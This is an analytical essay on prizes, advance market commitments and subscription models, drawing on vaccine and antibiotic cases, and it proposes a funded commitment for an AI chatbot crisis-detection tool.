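There is little good evidence on whether prizes produce inventions. A review by Kudymowa and colleagues for the think tank Rethink Priorities found only one study that established an effect of goal-based prizes on the number of inventions. It covered English agricultural competitions from 1839 to 1939, where one more medal was associated with 8% more patents. The reviewers doubt that we can infer much about modern prizes from this result.

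Prizes can also draw people into a field. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a desert, and no car finished the course. It doubled the prize, and five cars finished the next year. Over the following decade, researchers who took part in the second race worked with 31% more coauthors a year than comparable researchers. Prizes that honour past work may have this effect too. Scientific topics recognised by such prizes went on to attract about 40% more publications.

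Kudymowa and colleagues estimate that competitors for a large prize typically spend two to ten times its value. In the entry calculation, firms spend no more than they expect to win, so they must have other reasons for the extra spending, such as prestige, future sales or overconfidence. Medals seem to motivate people more than money does. But a small tool maker still needs money to pay its staff, and it can expect few future sales from a crisis classifier.

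The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $30 million in total, including $20 million for the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. Nobody had won by the final deadline in 2018, which followed several extensions. SpaceIL, one of the teams, carried on and crashed a lander on the Moon a year later, in a mission that cost about $100 million. The first prize would have covered only about a fifth of that. Because nobody won, the sponsor kept its money and the teams had to bear their own costs.

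Vague or changing rules can also discourage future competitors, even if the sponsor doesn't break its promise outright. In another X Prize contest, the organisers added rules midway, and many teams dropped out. The organisers then withheld the grand prize from teams that had met the numerical criteria but failed a subjective assessment.

A prize with a clear target can still reward the wrong thing. Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting how its customers would rate films, and paid it in 2009. It never used the full winning algorithm, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. A prize-winning crisis classifier could also go unused if it were too slow or expensive to run on every conversation.

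### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy the vaccines for poorer countries.

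Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) helped design the rules and describe them in *Advance Market Commitments*. A manufacturer had to sign a ten-year contract to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion as a top-up on its early sales. Projected demand was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year would get 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each promised that amount in 2010 and later increased their supply.

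Tying the subsidy to promised supply prevented a company from building a small factory and collecting the whole fund slowly. Because donors had promised the subsidy in advance, it also gave manufacturers some protection against buyers bargaining the price down once the factories existed. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyses commitments mainly as a solution to this problem. Tool makers face the same problem.

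By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses. The programme has reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, vaccination cost about $83 for each year of healthy life it saved.

The main criticism is that the commitment didn't bring about the invention. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed in 2007, and vaccines for the strains in poorer countries were in late-stage trials. The only later entrant by 2020 was the Serum Institute of India, which also received substantial push funding. Kudymowa and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested a commitment as a way to encourage research. America's advance orders for COVID-19 vaccines, such as $2 billion for 100 million doses from Pfizer, came closer to such a test, but demand for those vaccines was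 enormous anyway, and public money had supported the underlying science for decades.

The commitment probably sped up supply. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international programme bought without a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. One comparison can't rule out other causes, and Kremer and colleagues accept that they don't know what would have happened without the commitment.

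Other critics said donors paid too much. Kudymowa and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $4,722 per child saved, which is high compared with other vaccine programmes. The manufacturers later accepted $2.90 a dose, so at least one would probably have taken part for less than $3.50. Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little is a worse mistake. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the manufacturers would refuse the lower price.

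Few advance market commitments (AMCs) have followed. CGD blames their high price, the time they take to design and the lack of institutions that can run them. It proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold the money, arrange independent checks and standardise contracts. One successor is Frontier, a $1.8 billion commitment by the payments company Stripe and others to buy carbon removal.

Copying a classifier costs almost nothing, so an advance market commitment for safety tools wouldn't need to pay for factories. It would mainly need to get AI companies to install the tools. That would be harder than getting countries to adopt the vaccine, because most of the eligible countries wanted it.

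### Antibiotics that nobody buys

Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to stop bacteria from becoming resistant, so a valuable drug may hardly sell. In 2012 Congress gave qualifying antibiotics five extra years of market exclusivity, but few truly new drugs followed. According to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, nobody has discovered a new class of antibiotics since the 1980s.

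Exclusivity is worth little to a company that has few sales to protect. Suppose an antibiotic earns $20 million a year, and the extra protection covers its sixth to tenth years on the market. At 10% interest, that protection is worth about $47 million on the day of approval, even if the company would earn nothing in those years without it. This is a small fraction of the $800 million to $1 billion that a new drug can cost.

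Some companies fail even after meeting all the requirements of the incentives. Achaogen won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that several small companies have gone bankrupt after winning approval. Some stopped making their drugs, according to the Office of Buddy Carter's *PASTEUR Act 2026 One Pager* (2026).

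An approved drug without customers isn't always a market failure, though. CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* covers the withdrawal of Recarbrio, which the FDA first approved in 2019. The head of an antibiotic investment fund saw the withdrawal as more evidence of a broken market. Brad Spellberg, chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, said the drug "was never going to be used" because it differed too little from its rivals. But another specialist said it was one of the few preferred options for a difficult infection. A funder that paid for every approved antibiotic would also pay for drugs that add very little.

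Subscriptions are the main response. In Britain's pilot, the health service agreed to pay a fixed annual fee for each of two antibiotics, initially £10 million, according to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*. In the expanded scheme, experts score each drug. A drug that gets at least 80% of the available points earns £20 million a year in England, one that gets 50% to 59% earns £5 million, and one below 50% earns nothing. Contracts last three years at first and can run for up to 15. The health service can change a drug's fee as its value changes, or end the contract.

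The fee doesn't depend on how much the company sells, so the company has no reason to encourage overuse. Similarly, a tool maker paid for each alert would have a reason to raise too many alarms, and a fixed fee would remove that reason.

Britain can't support a new antibiotic by itself. The top fee in its subscription scheme, paid for 15 years and discounted at 10% a year, is worth about £150 million today. The scheme's budget is £100 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. That would pay for only five drugs in the top band.

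The scheme is also late. NHS England invited bids in August 2024 for contracts due to start in April 2026. In June 2026 the health minister Sharon Hodgson told Parliament that awards were likely in November and that contracts would begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Hodgson 2026, *Antimicrobials*). A government report in December still gave 2027 as the starting date (Marshall 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). Unlike a large drug company, a start-up might not survive a year's wait for its first payment.

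The US has no national subscription scheme. The PASTEUR Act would pay $75 million to $300 million a year for each qualifying drug. Members of Congress introduced it in 2020 and again in 2026, adding a scoring system after colleagues worried that officials would have too much discretion. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development* says that Congress has not yet passed it. A newer bill, the Stop Superbugs Act, would instead support clinical trials. The EU adopted a drug law reform on 25 November 2026 that provides for voluntary subscriptions, but according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), researchers are still calling on Germany to implement them.

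### Proposals for AI safety prizes

Several writers have recently proposed prizes and advance market commitments for AI safety. They argue mainly that employees and founders of AI companies may soon give away far more money than the few existing grantmakers can distribute with care. A prize lets a funder pay strangers for a result without first judging who is likely to achieve it. Proposals include a prize of at least $100 million, smaller bounties of $50,000 to $500,000, and a commitment to top up the price of approved safety tools.

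In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes suit some problems much better than others. Devices that verify how a data centre uses its chips are a good target, because engineers can specify what the devices must do. Monitoring a powerful AI model with a weaker one is less clear-cut, though a prize based on a benchmark might work. Delaney thinks policy research is too subjective for prizes, and doubts that anyone can specify in enough technical detail a solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

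Crisis detection isn't on Delaney's list. It probably belongs near the middle, because experts can score a detector on hidden conversations, but the score only partly measures whether users are safer.

Delaney also sets out the main objections to prizes. Competitors will exploit badly written winning conditions. They may also hide useful results from one another and repeat the same work. A large prize can draw researchers away from more important problems, and many researchers can't afford to work for years without pay. Delaney suggests offering grants alongside the prize, and smaller prizes for partial results that teams share.

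Another claimed advantage is that a funder can invest the money until someone wins, but the funder gains only if it expects better returns than the competitors do. If the investment doubles in the meantime, the prize costs the funder half as much in today's money. As a commenter on Delaney's essay points out, though, competitors with equally good investments will also value the future prize at half as much.

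Another objection is that many alignment problems lack a reliable measure of success, and AI systems may already be able to make progress on those that have one. A prize for a measurable problem could therefore overpay for work that is about to become cheap. Prizes also save less expert time than they seem to, because someone still has to write the rules and judge the entries. One proposal would spend a few million dollars on choosing and valuing goals before offering any rewards.

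### A commitment for a crisis-detection tool

Most chatbots still miss indirect signs of suicide risk, so a tool that detects them would have to be partly new. A commitment to buy one could look like this:

| Question | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | AI companies, in proportion to their users, with charities making up any shortfall. An independent trustee holds the full $80 million from the start. |
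| What does the fund buy? | A detector of indirect signs of suicide risk, with three years of updates and support. |
| Which test must it pass? | On hidden conversations, it must catch at least half of the cases that current safeguards miss, without more false alarms. A randomised rollout must then show fewer bad replies. |
| What adoption is required? | An AI company must run it on all adult consumer conversations and link its alerts to a safer reply or human help. |
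| Who may use it? | Any AI company, for at most $500,000 a year. Apps with fewer than ten million weekly users pay nothing. |
| What happens when models change? | The detector must pass a fresh test every year and after each major model release. Yearly payments stop if it fails or adds nothing to the new model's own safeguards. |

The fund would spend its money in four ways:

- up to $24 million on grants that cover half the costs of four teams
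- $20 million for passing the test and the rollout, which successful teams share
- up to $27 million on adoption, at $1.5 million a year for each of up to six large AI companies
- $9 million on testing.

The $500,000 fee serves the same purpose as the payments countries made towards their vaccines. Kremer and colleagues explain that such payments keep donors from wasting money on products that meet a technical specification but nobody wants. At that fee, using the detector for three years also costs less than the $3 million each company would need to copy it.

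In the earlier example, developing a classifier costs $12 million and has a one-in-three chance of success. With four large adopters, a successful classifier would earn $44 million, or about $40 million after allowing for interest. If grants cover half the development cost and four good teams enter, there is an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. Each team can then expect to earn about $8 million, more than the $6 million it must fund itself. A team with a one-in-twenty chance of success could expect at most $2 million, so it would stay out even with the grant. Without grants, the same rewards would attract only one good team, and the chance of getting a working classifier would fall to one in three.

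If a working detector prevented $20 million of harm a year at each of the four companies, the expected benefit over three years would be about $193 million. Research and testing would cost $57 million. The fund's expected spending would be about $63 million, more than twice what ROOST raised for its first four years.

### Where the design could fail

The AI companies could refuse to install the detector. If teams expected that, they would consider only the $20 million when deciding whether to enter, and at most one would enter, even with a grant. The fund should therefore open only after at least four large companies have signed contracts to host the rollout and install any detector that passes. A company that has already paid into the fund has some reason to sign, but one with poor safeguards may not want an outsider to measure them.

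Buyers who would have paid anyway are a bigger problem. Suppose two of the four companies were about to build equally good detectors themselves. The fund would still spend $9 million on their adoption, but the expected benefit would fall by half to $96 million. If three of the four were about to build their own, the expected benefit would be $48 million, less than the cost of the research and testing. Charging large companies the full $2 million a year wouldn't solve this, because copying the detector would cost them half as much as paying that fee for three years.

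The fund could pay only where the new detector beats a company's own safeguards. But a company might then neglect those safeguards to qualify, so the fund would have to measure them before announcing the scheme. The fund should also avoid paying for anything the law already requires. The sketch leaves out children's accounts because Adam's Law will require companies to protect children in California from July 2027.

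Companies that pay into the fund may also try to influence the target. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with products close to market lobby for specifications that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. An AI company might push for a test that its existing classifier nearly passes. Clinicians and researchers with no stake in any entrant should set the test, and the trustee should publish the pass mark before teams spend any money.

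Model changes expose the tool maker to a risk that a vaccine manufacturer doesn't face. If teams expected the detector to be obsolete after one year, a successful detector would be worth only about $27 million. Each of four teams would then expect to earn less than the $6 million it had to invest, so one would drop out. Promising all three years of payments would keep the fourth team, but the fund might spend $12 million on a detector that no longer helped anyone. A larger payment for passing the test would also attract teams, but it would weaken their incentive to keep the detector working.

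Small companion apps might not benefit from the detector even though it is free to them. The tool maker earns nothing extra for helping them install it, and the apps' developers may lack the staff to respond to its alerts. The fund could treat a group of apps with ten million users in total as one large company and pay the tool maker for the group's adoption.

AI may also make detectors much cheaper to build. If the cost fell from $12 million to $3 million, a fixed grant of $6 million would attract teams that wanted only the grant, so each grant should instead repay half of what a team actually spends. The $20 million reward might also be too generous, but cutting it is risky. A $10 million cut would save the fund about $8 million on average, but the expected loss would exceed that saving if the cut lowered the chance of getting a detector worth $240 million by more than about three percentage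 points.
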